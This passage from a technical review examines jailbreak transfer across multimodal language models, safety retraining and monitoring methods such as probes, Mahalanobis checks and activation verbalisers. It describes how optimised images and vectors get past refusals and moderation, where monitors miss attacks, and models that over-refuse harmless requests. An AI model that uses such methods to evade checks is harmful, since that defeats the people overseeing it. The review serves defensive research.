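Any change to x therefore has the same effect on both networks. If the attacker instead adds a vector δ to the representation, the output changes by w · δ in the first network and by w · (Qδ) in the second. If w = δ = (1, 0) and Q is a quarter turn, the first output rises by 1 and the second doesn't change.

If Q is a random rotation or reflection in H dimensions, the effect on the second network is as likely to be in the wrong direction as in the right one. Its average size, as a share of the effect on the first network, is about

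√(2 / (πH))

For H = 4,096, a common width for a language model, this is 1.2%. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models don't differ by random rotations. The example shows only that an attack can fail to transfer between two models that behave identically on all ordinary inputs.

The first test of the idea used ten image classifiers with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. Changes to the pixels worked almost as well on the other classifiers as on the ones they were optimised for. Changes to the hidden states at several layers were just as effective on the attacked classifiers but mostly failed on the others. Attacks on the first layer sometimes transferred, perhaps because the networks' representations had not yet diverged much.

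For language models, they optimised 80 vectors to go before harmful requests. They could copy these only between models that take vectors of the same width, which left three groups, eight models in total. The vectors hardly ever made another model more harmful, whereas adversarial tokens had transferred to commercial models in the original GCG work. Results for the vectors varied a lot between repeated runs, and the comparison with GCG involves different models, so this experiment is weaker evidence than the one on classifiers.

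Optimised vectors did transfer between closely related models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved it at several points, giving 13 versions. Vectors optimised on one version often worked just as well on others. The average cosine similarity between two versions' hidden states for the same text was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. Centred kernel alignment, which measures whether two models treat the same inputs as similar and ignores rotations, reached 0.99 even for some independent pairs. Organising information in the same way may therefore not be enough for transfer, because a copied vector works only if the models' coordinates also match.

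The last experiments used vision-language models. Schaeffer and colleagues had failed to transfer images between Prismatic models, but text attacks did transfer. Gupta and colleagues optimised a text suffix on two models at a time and tried it on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100% and tended to be higher when the models shared a language model. Sharing a vision encoder made little difference.

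The researchers also compared how the models represented 100 pictures. No two models had similar adapter outputs, but models with the same language model had similar states in the last layer. When the researchers optimised the adapter's output directly instead of the pixels, the attack transferred to other models. It bypassed those models' encoders and adapters, which suggests that these had prevented image attacks from transferring. On this account, each adapter represents pictures in its own way, and an adversarial image exploits details of that representation which other adapters don't share.

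This account has some difficulties. All vision-language models take pixels, so an image is shared data in the same sense as a text. Gupta and colleagues classify images with attacks on representations because, from the language model's side, a picture is a set of vectors from outside its vocabulary. This classification is reasonable for adapter models, but it partly assumes what it is meant to explain. The contrast with text is also less clear in other work. *Align is not Enough* (2025) found that both GCG suffixes and adversarial images lost much of their effect on other multimodal models. Poor transfer is common but not universal. *GPO-V* (2026) reports success rates of 65–72% for jailbreak images transferred between diffusion vision-language models, which generate many parts of an answer in parallel instead of one token at a time.

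### Transfer to commercial models

A different kind of adversarial image does transfer to commercial models. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered photographs so that models would describe a different scene, such as a market. They optimised the images on three public CLIP encoders, without using the commercial models. An attack counted as successful if a judge model rated the description similar enough to that of the target scene. The table shows success rates in percent.

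| Pixel budget | GPT-5.4 | Claude 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 | Average of six commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 52.0 | 40.0 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| 12/255 | 64.0 | 63.0 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
| 16/255 | 77.2 | 81.6 | 80.9 | 81.4 |

Across ten commercial models, the attack's average success rate at the largest budget was 77.1%, compared with 36.2% for a 2025 method that used the same encoders. With high reasoning effort, its success rate on GPT-5.5 rose from 64% to 70%. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) also improved on earlier attacks of this kind against commercial models, including GPT-5.4, though it found simple transfer less effective on these than on open models.

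These attacks probably transfer because they target something models have in common. Different encoders may use different coordinates, but they all have to distinguish a market from a kitchen, and a pattern that makes several encoders represent a market may do the same in another. Attackers have no such shared meaning to target when they optimise an image to override refusals. Bailey and colleagues had already drawn this distinction between changing what a picture appears to show and hiding instructions in it.

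Misperception can still defeat a safety measure. Nie and colleagues asked models whether pictures contained illegal activity, violence, sexual content or shocking content. After the attack, GPT-5.5's detection rate fell from 76.3% to 9.1% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 65.7% to 1.0%. One model described a violent picture as people walking near a wall. This is a serious problem for companies that use these models to moderate images. The attack is less useful for getting dangerous help, because a model that mistakes a photograph of a bomb for a kitchen can't explain how to build the bomb.

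Transferred images can therefore change how commercial models interpret an image, but that doesn't establish that an image optimised on open models would also make them comply with a typed harmful request. The main evidence against such jailbreaks transferring comes from open models that are now one to three years old. If newer models come to represent images more similarly, as Gupta and colleagues consider possible, jailbreak images could transfer more easily.

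### Which part of the model fails

In the jailbreak experiments by Qi, Bailey and Schaeffer and their colleagues, the user typed the harmful request. Typed words pass through every layer, so skipped processing alone can't explain why the models so often complied. The image must have interfered with the models' ability to recognise the request as harmful or to write a refusal, perhaps by drawing attention away from the request, as added vectors can.

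The encoder is another possible cause. Nie and colleagues' results show that small changes to the pixels can greatly change an encoder's output. Tests with image cleaning also suggest that jailbreaks depend on fine patterns. Qi and colleagues added noise to their adversarial images, then used a diffusion model to reconstruct clean pictures. For the image made without a limit on pixel changes, this reduced toxic continuations from 66.0% to 31–34%, about the same as with an ordinary picture. An attacker who knew about the cleaning might be able to get around it. However, attacks can succeed without a vulnerable encoder. Embedding-space attacks work on text models that have no encoder, and Gupta and colleagues' attack on the adapter's output doesn't use one either.

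To separate these weaknesses, researchers would have to attack the same model at each stage with the same typed requests. They could optimise the pixels, the encoder's features, the adapter's output and the hidden states after a chosen layer. For attacks on the pixels, they should also measure how much the encoder and adapter amplify a change:

amplification = ‖proj(f(x′)) − proj(f(x))‖ / ‖x′ − x‖

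The encoder and adapter contribute to the weakness if a tiny change to the pixels moves the visual tokens much further than random noise of the same size does. The language model also contributes if a small change to the visual tokens is enough to stop a refusal.

Testing the role of the early layers is harder. Researchers could optimise vectors of the same length at the input and at layer 8, then compare how large a change each attack needs. A smaller change at layer 8 might mean that the early layers had offered some protection, or only that the attack had fewer layers to pass through before the output. Running the same comparison with a harmless goal, such as making the model name the wrong colour, would show how much of the difference is unrelated to refusal.

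## Whether further training closes the gap

If training on a few thousand harmful images paired with refusals makes a model refuse new kinds of harmful image, a lack of such training probably caused much of the weakness. If training on text alone has the same effect, the model's layers can already use what the adapter delivers, which is evidence against the skipped-processing explanation. Researchers have tried both, as well as adversarial training, in which an attack runs during training and the model learns to withstand it.

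### Training on harmful images

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, compared several kinds of safety training on two LLaVA models with 7 billion parameters. They changed only the language model and froze the encoder and adapter. One training set was the FigStep benchmark of instructions written in images. Another was JailBreakV, which mixes attacks from eight sources. Fine-tuning taught the models to answer these inputs with a refusal. The researchers also tried unlearning, which minimises

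L = −0.5 L(harmful answer) + L(refusal) + D(harmless)

The first term makes the harmful answer less probable and the second makes a refusal more probable. The third keeps the model's answers to harmless inputs close to the original ones.

The table shows the percentage of attacks on LLaVA-1.5 that succeeded, according to the safety classifier Llama Guard. Jailbreak in Pieces combines an optimised image with harmless text. The last column uses JailBreakV attacks that the researchers kept out of training.

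| Training | Typed requests | Jailbreak in Pieces | JailBreakV, held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2 | 75.7 | 37.5 |
| Fine-tuning on FigStep | 15.1 | 61.1 | 38.2 |
| Unlearning on FigStep | 11.1 | 28.5 | 21.0 |
| Fine-tuning on JailBreakV | 9.8 | 7.9 | 6.8 |
| Unlearning on text only | 6.0 | 7.5 | 1.8 |

Fine-tuning on one style of image barely helped with other styles, but fine-tuning on varied images did help. The improvement on Jailbreak in Pieces suggests that the model learned more than the styles it had seen. These results support the explanation that the gap comes from missing training, and that more training can narrow it if the examples are varied. But nobody optimised the test images against the retrained models, so a new search might still find images that bypass their safety training.

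Gatys and Palaskar also froze the encoder and adapter when they trained Qwen3-VL-8B to refuse harmful requests for points and boxes. Refusals rose sharply although the visual tokens stayed the same, so the language model had evidently been failing to act on information it already had. To keep the trained model from refusing too much, they included 1,400 harmless requests on sensitive subjects in the full training mix, with answers written by the original model.

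### Training on text alone

Chakraborty and colleagues found that text-only unlearning protected LLaVA-1.5 from image attacks at least as well as fine-tuning on varied images, and took 2.2 hours instead of 14. In LLaVA-1.6, it reduced the success rate of Jailbreak in Pieces from 54.9% to 2.1%. They conclude that the range of harms in the training data matters more than whether the data include images. However, their comparison changes both the training method and the data. It doesn't include fine-tuning on text or unlearning on JailBreakV. Unlearning on FigStep also did much better than fine-tuning on FigStep.

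*One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren et al., 2026) repeated the text-only unlearning, using 1,500 harmful text examples, on LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS, which takes in images through cross-attention. On 500 FigStep images, fewer than 0.5% of the attacks succeeded against each model, as measured by Llama Guard. The paper also cites the 2024 study that introduced VLGuard, an image safety dataset, as evidence that text-only fine-tuning is not enough. Both findings may be right, since fine-tuning lacks unlearning's penalty on harmful answers.

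Training in the opposite direction, from images to text, transferred less well. After unlearning on 1,500 image attacks, LLaVA still gave harmful answers to 10 of 72 typed prompts, IDEFICS to 7 and InstructBLIP to 2. Balaji and colleagues attribute the differences to how each model combines images and text, but three models are too few to establish this. They reduced the count to 1 for LLaVA and 0 for the others by training only the modules that most strongly linked the two kinds of input. A keyword test instead showed LLaVA's rate of harmful answers rising slightly, from 40.3% to 43.1%. They say this is because the test counted LLaVA's often incoherent answers as harmful.

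The protection from text training also had limits. Balaji and colleagues made 90 new images of written requests in 11 styles, including role play, obfuscation and other languages. They report that these images recovered 58–69% of the harmful behaviour that unlearning had suppressed. However, they also give a success rate of 19.2% before their own improvement, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The models had already resisted FigStep's written requests, so the new wording may have mattered more than the use of images. Testing the same 90 requests as typed text would show whether it did.

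Success after text-only unlearning doesn't prove that a model recognises harm in images. Unlearning penalises harmful answers, and a model reads its own answer as ordinary text. It could therefore fail to recognise a picture as harmful and still turn away from a harmful answer after starting it. Chakraborty and colleagues observed unlearned models starting to comply and then turning away. Missing training remains a good explanation of the weakness, but the missing training need not have involved harmful images.

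In a newer paper, *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) used only text to train models to ignore prompt injections, which are instructions that someone hides in a document or web page that a model reads for a user. For each training example, a second model searched through 240 attempts for an effective injection. They also changed the training loss. Standard preference training keeps a model close to its undefended version on attacked inputs, where that version behaves badly. SecPO instead compares the model with the undefended version's behaviour on the same input without the injection.

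They then tested Qwen3.6-27B on images with instructions written on them, which an attacker could revise up to 1,600 times. None of the attacks succeeded, while 77–100% succeeded on a model trained with weaker, fixed text injections. Accuracy on ordinary document images fell only from 96.0% to 95.2%. Text training can therefore control how a model responds to real adapter outputs, at least when the images contain words, and the strength of that training matters a great deal. The result is weaker evidence about refusal, because this model learned to ignore instructions in a marked part of its input, which doesn't require judging whether they are harmful. The attacker also revised words rather than optimising pixels.

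### Training against the worst nearby vector

Adversarial training on text is slow because the attack has to search over tokens. In 2024, Xhonneux and others proposed a faster method in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. It runs a small embedding-space attack at each training step. The general form is

min over θ of max over δ of L(θ, e + δ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every token i

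Here θ is the model's weights, e is the token embeddings of a harmful request, and δ is the changes to those embeddings. The inner step searches for the δ that does the most damage, and the outer step adjusts θ to withstand it. The radius ε limits how far each embedding can move.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, describe the loss in more detail. The attack picks the δ that makes a harmful answer y most probable. Training then minimises

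α [log p(y | e + δ) − log p(r | e + δ)] − log p(b | a)

where r is a refusal, a is an ordinary request, b is its proper answer and α sets the balance between safety and usefulness.

A hypothetical model whose embeddings are single numbers shows how the radius, the furthest an attack can move an embedding, affects what training can fix. The model refuses any request above 0.8, so it refuses a harmful request at 1.0 and answers a harmless one at 0.6. With a radius of 0.3, the attack can move the harmful request to 0.7, and the model complies. Training can fix this by lowering the threshold to 0.65, and the model still answers the harmless request. With a radius of 0.5, the attack can move the harmful request to 0.5. The threshold must then fall below 0.5, so the model refuses the harmless request too.

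Fu and Wang trained six models with a radius of 0.05. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against five of them before and after training. In the PAIR attack, another language model rewrites the request. The last column shows how often a judge model preferred each model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Preferred answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6 → 12.6 | 64.4 → 7.8 | 76.9 → 36.7 |
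| Mistral 7B | 74.6 → 7.4 | 56.0 → 12.2 | 91.0 → 15.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0 → 23.6 | 24.2 → 13.4 | 86.7 → 67.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2 → 20.6 | 46.2 → 15.2 | 91.1 → 77.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8 → 18.0 | 21.0 → 4.4 | 64.0 → 41.8 |

It isn't obvious why training on altered vectors should help against text. Fu and Wang studied this in a much simpler model, a one-layer attention network without the usual nonlinear steps. The network sees N worked examples of a numerical problem and has to solve another. An attacker changes the last M examples by up to ρ each. Fu and Wang prove that the error under attack is at most of the order of

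(1 + Mρ²/N²) × Σσᵢ⁴ / (σₘᵢₙ⁴ + ε⁴)

plus a constant. The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. For a given matrix, a larger training radius ε lowers this limit. The reason is roughly that the matrix turns a change in the input into a change in the embedding, and the network has already practised on such changes.

The proof concerns only a limit on the error, and the network it analyzes has nothing like refusal. The proof also doesn't fully explain the success against GCG. In LLaVA-1.5, which is built on Vicuna, token embeddings have an average length of 1.08. Two such vectors at right angles are about 1.5 apart, or 30 times the training radius, so replacing one token with another usually moves the input far outside the range covered in training. The models evidently learned something that extends past the radius,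 but how far is unknown, and LLaVA-1.5's very long visual tokens lie nearly 800 radii from any typical token embedding.

### Requests that training never covered

Continuous adversarial training also leaves large gaps in a model's defenses against text prompts. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) argues that this training finds the worst changes to the requests in its training set but does not cover other natural ways of asking for the same thing. Hu and colleagues generated such requests with a diffusion language model, which can fill in any part of a text and so can start from a harmful answer and propose prompts that would lead to it.

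The researchers produced 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour, kept the 16 most effective and ran continuous adversarial training on these, a combination they call DAT. The table shows attack success rates on Llama 3 8B, in percent. "Random changes" is an attack that keeps altering the text at random, and "generated prompts" come from the diffusion model. "Any attack" counts a behaviour if at least one of five attacks succeeded. The last column shows how often the model complied with harmless requests from XSTest that sound dangerous.

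| Training | GCG | Random changes | Generated prompts | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Continuous | 4 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Latent | 9 | 0 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| Generated prompts only | 20 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

Continuous training almost eliminated the attacks that search around a given request, but did little against the generated prompts. Increasing the radius could not close the gap, because Hu and colleagues had already set it to infinity and limited the attack only by its number of steps. The search moves towards whatever most favours the harmful answer, and apparently misses the many ordinary phrasings that also elicit it.

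Training on more varied prompts also helped here, cutting the success rate of the generated attacks from 54% with one generated prompt per behaviour to 22% with 16. A model trained on the 16 least effective prompts resisted only 39% of these attacks, while one trained on the 16 most effective resisted 78%. The comparison favours DAT, because its training prompts and the strongest attack in the test come from the same method.

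If such training misses ordinary rephrasings, it may well miss photographs, which differ far more from typed requests. The missed rephrasings are a gap in training that room to search doesn't explain, because the generated prompts are fluent text and don't depend on finding a quirk in one model.

Chen and colleagues, who developed SecPO, found no benefit from continuous training. They inserted ten adjustable vectors into each text injection, starting from the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "of". They tried three positions and two lengths of attack on Llama 3.1 8B. The table compares these variants with training on fixed text injections, and all of them used standard preference training. MMLU-Pro is a test of knowledge and reasoning.

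| Training | Attack success (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed text injections | 1.8 | 46.7 |
| Vectors at random positions, 5 steps | 7.0 | 45.3 |
| Vectors at random positions, 10 steps | 4.4 | 40.4 |
| Vectors between sentences, 5 steps | 3.3 | 45.2 |
| Vectors between sentences, 10 steps | 2.2 | 25.9 |
| Vectors at the end, 5 steps | 4.4 | 46.7 |
| Vectors at the end, 10 steps | 2.2 | 38.9 |

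Longer attacks made the training more effective but damaged the model's abilities. The test used only fixed injections, which the comparison model already resisted 98.2% of the time, so there was almost no room for improvement. Attacks that adapt to the model succeeded against the comparison model in 85–95% of cases, but the continuous versions weren't tested against them. Training against text found by search reduced the success rate of one adaptive attack from 89.1% to 29.2%, and to 12.3% with the SecPO loss.

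### The cost in harmless requests

A model that refused everything would score perfectly on all these tests of harmful inputs. Every adversarial training method that Hu and colleagues compared made Llama 3 8B refuse more harmless questions, and the original model already failed to answer a third of them. Some of the apparent improvement is probably a general shift towards refusal rather than better recognition of harm.

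Making the training stricter can worsen this. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) gave more weight to the examples on which the attack did best. They weighted each example in proportion to exp(Lᵢ/τ), where Lᵢ is its loss, so with τ = 1, a loss of 3 counts about seven times as much as a loss of 1. On Mistral 7B, the weighting cut average attack success from 10.0% to 5.6%. On Llama 3 8B, one version stopped every attack in the test, but its score on 40 simple harmless queries fell to 65%. Another version let 4.5% of attacks through and stayed about as useful as the model trained without the weighting.

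Better methods can recover some of the lost usefulness. Fu and Wang added a penalty that evens out the singular values of the embedding matrix. This raised Vicuna's rate of preferred answers from 36.7% to 65.1%, while GCG's success rate rose only from 12.6% to 16.4%. But the same penalty made their Llama 3 model less useful. Commercial models may also lose some usefulness. Chen and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.0 completed 70.0% of the harmless tasks in one test of AI agents, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5, and that excessive refusals explain much of Claude's lower score.

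Teaching a model where to stop refusing is harder with images. *Safe in Its Own Words* explains that the safety of a request depends on the picture and the words together, so people have to label many combinations. It also finds that training a multimodal reasoning model on a teacher's safe responses can greatly increase refusals of borderline requests. Chakraborty and colleagues found that their models' accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures barely changed, but those questions don't test whether a model will now refuse to discuss a museum's photograph of a bomb.

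### Perturbing the middle layers

Latent adversarial training, which Casper, Sheshadri and others developed from 2024, changes the hidden states inside the network instead of the embeddings:

min over θ of max over δ of L(θ, h(ℓ) + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The layers after ℓ continue from the altered state and must still produce a refusal. A related method removes features linked to refusal from the residual stream during training, so that the model learns to refuse without them. Of these methods, latent training most resembles late insertion, because the later layers are trained on states that the earlier layers did not produce. In the invented model with two attention heads, such training could lower the refusal threshold from 0.6 to 0.3, and the evidence from the later head alone would then be enough to trigger a refusal.

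Whether latent training does this for images is unknown. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, it did no better than continuous training, but all the attacks were text. Latent training also starts from the hidden states of typed requests, which visual tokens resemble only loosely. In the pairs described earlier, the cosine similarity between visual tokens and middle-layer text states was at most about 0.4. At a similarity of 0.4, the distance between the two is at least 0.92 times the text state's length, whatever the visual token's length. A radius large enough to reach the visual token would also include many harmless states.

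None of the studies of continuous or latent training described here tested the trained models on unrestricted vectors or adapter outputs. However, unrestricted vectors defeated the defences compared in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*. The nearest test for adapter outputs is SecPO's, which used pictures of written instructions on a model trained against text found by search. A direct test would be fairly quick, since Fu and Wang's training took about 15 minutes per model. Researchers could apply continuous or latent training to the language model inside LLaVA, using only text, and then compare how often LLaVA refuses harmful photographs and harmless photographs that look alarming.

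## What monitors could detect

Further training makes models refuse more harmful requests, but not all of them. Companies therefore also run monitors, separate checks that can block a request, stop an answer or alert a person. A monitor can work even when the model doesn't refuse, as long as it finds evidence of harm at some stage between the upload and the answer. The available evidence differs by stage. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits remain poorly understood.

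### Before the input reaches the model

A filter that classifies only the typed text could stop many attacks that use optimised images. In experiments by Qi et al., Bailey et al. and Schaeffer et al., the user typed the harmful request and the image disrupted the model's refusal. The image can't affect a filter that never receives it. But the same filter would see almost no evidence of harm if someone uploaded a photograph of a bomb and typed "How do I build this?".

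A text filter can also check images and audio if software first extracts the words from pictures and transcribes speech. This should cover instructions written in an image and most spoken requests. But a transcript leaves out the speaker's voice, so the filter would not detect that a child is the one asking how to use a power drill. A filter's accuracy also depends on the language of the prompt. *OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) compared several filters on six multilingual collections of prompts. On average, Llama Guard 3 classified 56.5% of the prompts correctly, and PolyGuard, a filter trained on many languages, classified 83.2% correctly.

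An image classifier can recognise the bomb in the photograph, but if it receives only the picture, it can't distinguish a user who wants to build the bomb from one asking about a museum exhibit. Some newer guard models take in the whole request. *OmniGuard* (2025), which is unrelated to Verma's system of the same name, presents two guard models that accept and reason about text, images, video and audio. The larger one has 7 billion parameters and consistently outperformed the general and specialised models in the comparison.

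A separate guard also encodes images differently from the main model. Images optimised to override refusals seldom transfer between models, so one made for the main model probably won't disable the guard. Images altered to change what they appear to show, such as those by Nie and colleagues, are a greater threat because they do transfer.

### Checks on injected vectors

For typed text, every legitimate vector is a row of the embedding table, so the software can reject any vector that doesn't exactly match a row. This would catch both optimised vectors and random noise. A simpler option is for the service to accept only token numbers and look up the vectors itself. Checking only a vector's length or nearest token would work much worse, because successful attack vectors can keep almost the same length and direction as the embeddings they started from. These measures don't help if someone has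 written an optimised vector into the table, so the operator should also compare the table with a trusted copy.

Visual tokens have no fixed list of valid vectors, and even ordinary ones lie far from the embeddings of text tokens, so a check calibrated on words could flag every photograph. A monitor has to compare visual tokens with normal adapter outputs. The operator can run a large collection of ordinary pictures through the same encoder and adapter, record the vectors, and flag new vectors that lie unusually far from the recorded ones.

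Plain distance is a poor measure of "unusually far", because adapter outputs vary much more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance allows for this. If μ is the average of the reference vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together, the distance of a new vector p is

D(p) = √[(p − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (p − μ)]

When the numbers vary independently, the Mahalanobis distance divides each deviation by its standard deviation before combining them. Suppose an adapter's normal outputs average (40, 0), with standard deviations of 5 and 0.5. The vector (50, 0) lies 10 units from the average, but its Mahalanobis distance is only 10/5 = 2, which is unremarkable. The vector (40, 3) lies 3 units away, but its Mahalanobis distance is 3/0.5 = 6. Its length is 40.1, which is close to normal, so a check on length would miss it.

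The covariance also reflects the adapter's rules. The two-pixel adapter described earlier always produced (x₁, x₂, x₁ + x₂). Its normal outputs don't vary in the direction (1, 1, −1), so any vector that breaks the rule gets a very large distance. (Σ then has no exact inverse, so in practice one adds a small constant to its diagonal.) This check should therefore be good at detecting someone who bypasses the adapter and supplies vectors directly. It is weaker against adversarial images, because their vectors come from the adapter and follow all of its rules. The check can flag these vectors only for having a rare combination of values, which is also true of the vectors from many X-rays, maps and screenshots.

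*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes the Mahalanobis distance as a mature tool for detecting unusual inputs. In MAAD, a benchmark for detecting misaligned behaviour, it was the strongest baseline overall across seven kinds of failure. RCS, a detector for vision-language models, measures how close an input lies to harmless examples relative to malicious ones. It reportedly outperforms JailDAM, which models only one class. These detectors work on the model's hidden states. No published test seems to have measured the Mahalanobis distance on adapter outputs, so its detection rate there is unknown.

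### Turning vectors into words

A large distance shows that a vector is unusual but not what it represents. LatentLens, which finds the text states most similar to a visual token, could supply that information. A monitor would look up the nearest words for every patch and check them for names of dangerous objects. According to Krojer and colleagues, the lookup takes about 29 milliseconds per image, so a million images would take about eight hours. Building the collection of text states took about 13 hours for each language model, and the collection took up 26 gigabytes. A collection built from one percent of the captions gave comparable results and took up about 250 megabytes.

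The monitor's reliability is a bigger problem than the compute it needs. About a third of visual tokens had no fitting word. The monitor has many chances to identify a large object, which covers many patches, but may have few chances to identify a small one. The stored states also come from captions that mostly describe everyday scenes, so the nearest match for a pipe bomb might be "pipe". An operator would have to add captions that name dangerous objects, and the monitor would still need the typed question to distinguish a cooking lesson from a threat.

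LatentLens is untested on adversarial inputs. An attack only has to disrupt the refusal, so an optimised image might leave the matching words unchanged and pass the monitor. If the image instead produced words unrelated to the visible scene, the monitor could compare them with a caption from a separate model and flag the mismatch. Hub neighbours would cause false alarms unless the operator removed them first.

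Other methods use trained models to read hidden states. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method with two networks that start as copies of the monitored model. The verbaliser V turns a hidden state h into a written description, and the reconstructor R turns the description back into a vector. The networks are trained to bring R(V(h)) as close to h as possible, which favours descriptions that leave out little. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally treated a situation as a test without saying so.

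In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the verbaliser is itself a language model, and it receives the hidden state h where a token embedding would normally go. It learns to interpret such vectors by training on hidden states paired with summaries of the preceding text. These pairs don't include images, so a verbaliser may need further training before it can describe visual tokens reliably.

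Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic is beginning to base production monitors on tools that turn internal activity into text, but that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. The need for these tools is growing because models write down less of their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

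Descriptions of hidden states can be incomplete or wrong, as *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) points out. To reduce such errors, its method has one model turn the hidden state back into text without access to the questions that will be asked, and a second model answer them from that text alone.

Another worry is that a reader may only restate the words near the position it reads. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on three versions of one model, each fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. All three versions received the same text, but the reader produced three different outputs, so it must have used the hidden states. It worked on these versions even though it had been trained only on the original model.

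*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found explanations that drew on the verbaliser's own processing instead of the monitored model's. It also compared the autoencoder's explanations with those of an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about hidden states. The two described the same state but shared only a minority of their concepts. According to the paper's formal analysis, a reader gives a monitor information beyond the transcript only when the hidden state holds something that the input doesn't reveal, such as a secret learned in fine-tuning. By that argument, a reader could give a lot of new information to a filter that has only the typed words, but much less to a guard model that also has the picture.

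### Probes on middle and late layers

A probe gives a score instead of a description, and it needs very little extra computation because the model has already computed the hidden states. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a middle layer to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has since put probes informed by this work into user-facing versions of Gemini. The table compares two of the probes with Gemini models prompted to classify the same requests. All figures are percentages.

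| Monitor | Ordinary requests flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks hidden in stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 1.1 | 11.4 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 70.5 | 47.6 |
| Selected probe | 0.7 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 6.7 | 16.0 | 13.4 | 10.6 | 33.9 |

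The linear probe missed nearly all the long attacks because it averages its score over every token, and hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens outweigh a short harmful request. The selected probe computes weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. Images can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a weapon covers 10 of 576 visual tokens, and a probe scores those tokens at 5 and the rest at −0.2. The average is −0.11, which counts as harmless, while a window containing only the weapon's tokens scores 5. But taking the highest score also lets a few odd tokens trigger a false alarm, and one probe of this general type flagged 82.1% of the long harmless prompts.

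Kramár and colleagues also combined the two approaches, using the probe's result in clear cases and sending uncertain ones to Gemini. When about 8% of requests went to Gemini, the weighted error was lower than for either method alone, although the error bars were wide. All of these tests used text, so the figures can't be carried over to photographs or speech.

#### From text to images and speech

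A linear probe trained on text computes w · h + b and raises an alarm when the result is above zero. If every picture adds the same offset m to the hidden state, the score becomes

w · (h + m) + b = (w · h + b) + w · m

The offset shifts every picture's score relative to the alarm threshold without changing how the pictures rank, so the probe might flag all of them or none.

The closest evidence comes from work on steering. D'Incà and colleagues compared how closely the states for harmful and harmless pictures aligned with the text refusal direction. In three models, the difference was close to zero until they re-centred the states. When they amplified the direction at layer 10 of Gemma 3 without re-centring, the model refused 96.4% of harmless pictures. A probe trained on text at that layer would probably flag most pictures too.

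Part of the improvement after the correction comes from measuring with cosine similarity. Subtracting a shared vector doesn't change the difference between two states' projections, but if it makes the states shorter, the same difference in projection produces a larger difference in cosine similarity. Some of the harm signal must therefore already have been in the uncorrected states, and a monitor may be able to recover it with a new threshold set using only ordinary pictures.

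Speech should be easier to monitor. Foo and Lee found largely the same refusal direction for speech and text, so a probe trained on text has a good chance of working on spoken words. Nobody seems to have tested this kind of transfer directly yet, by training a probe only on text and scoring it on matched photographs and recordings.

Verma and colleagues trained separate classifiers for images and speech, so their results don't show that a classifier trained on text would work on either. To choose a layer, they computed the average cosine similarity of matching pairs, such as a picture and its caption, and subtracted the average for mismatched pairs. This difference peaked at layer 22 of 28 for images in Molmo-7B and at layer 21 of 32 for speech in LLaMA-Omni. Small classifiers on these layers correctly classified 88.3% of image prompts and 93.1% of spoken prompts.

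The classifier behind the image result may partly have learned to tell datasets apart, because its harmful training examples came from two safety datasets and its harmless ones from a general benchmark. The image benchmarks listed for testing are all collections of attacks or unsafe requests, so the 88.3% probably measures detection and gives little information about false alarms. The classifier also works on an average over all tokens, so it could miss a small dangerous object.

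#### HiddenDetect and optimised images

*HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that needs no training. It applies the logit lens to the last position at each layer, then measures how similar the resulting scores are to a list of refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal". A few safe and unsafe examples were used to find the layers where the two kinds differed most, which were layers 16–29 in LLaVA-1.6. The table gives the AUC for each set of inputs.

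| Model | XSTest (text) | FigStep as text | FigStep as images | MM-SafetyBench (mostly images) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 0.868 | 0.976 | 0.846 | 0.997 | 0.922 |
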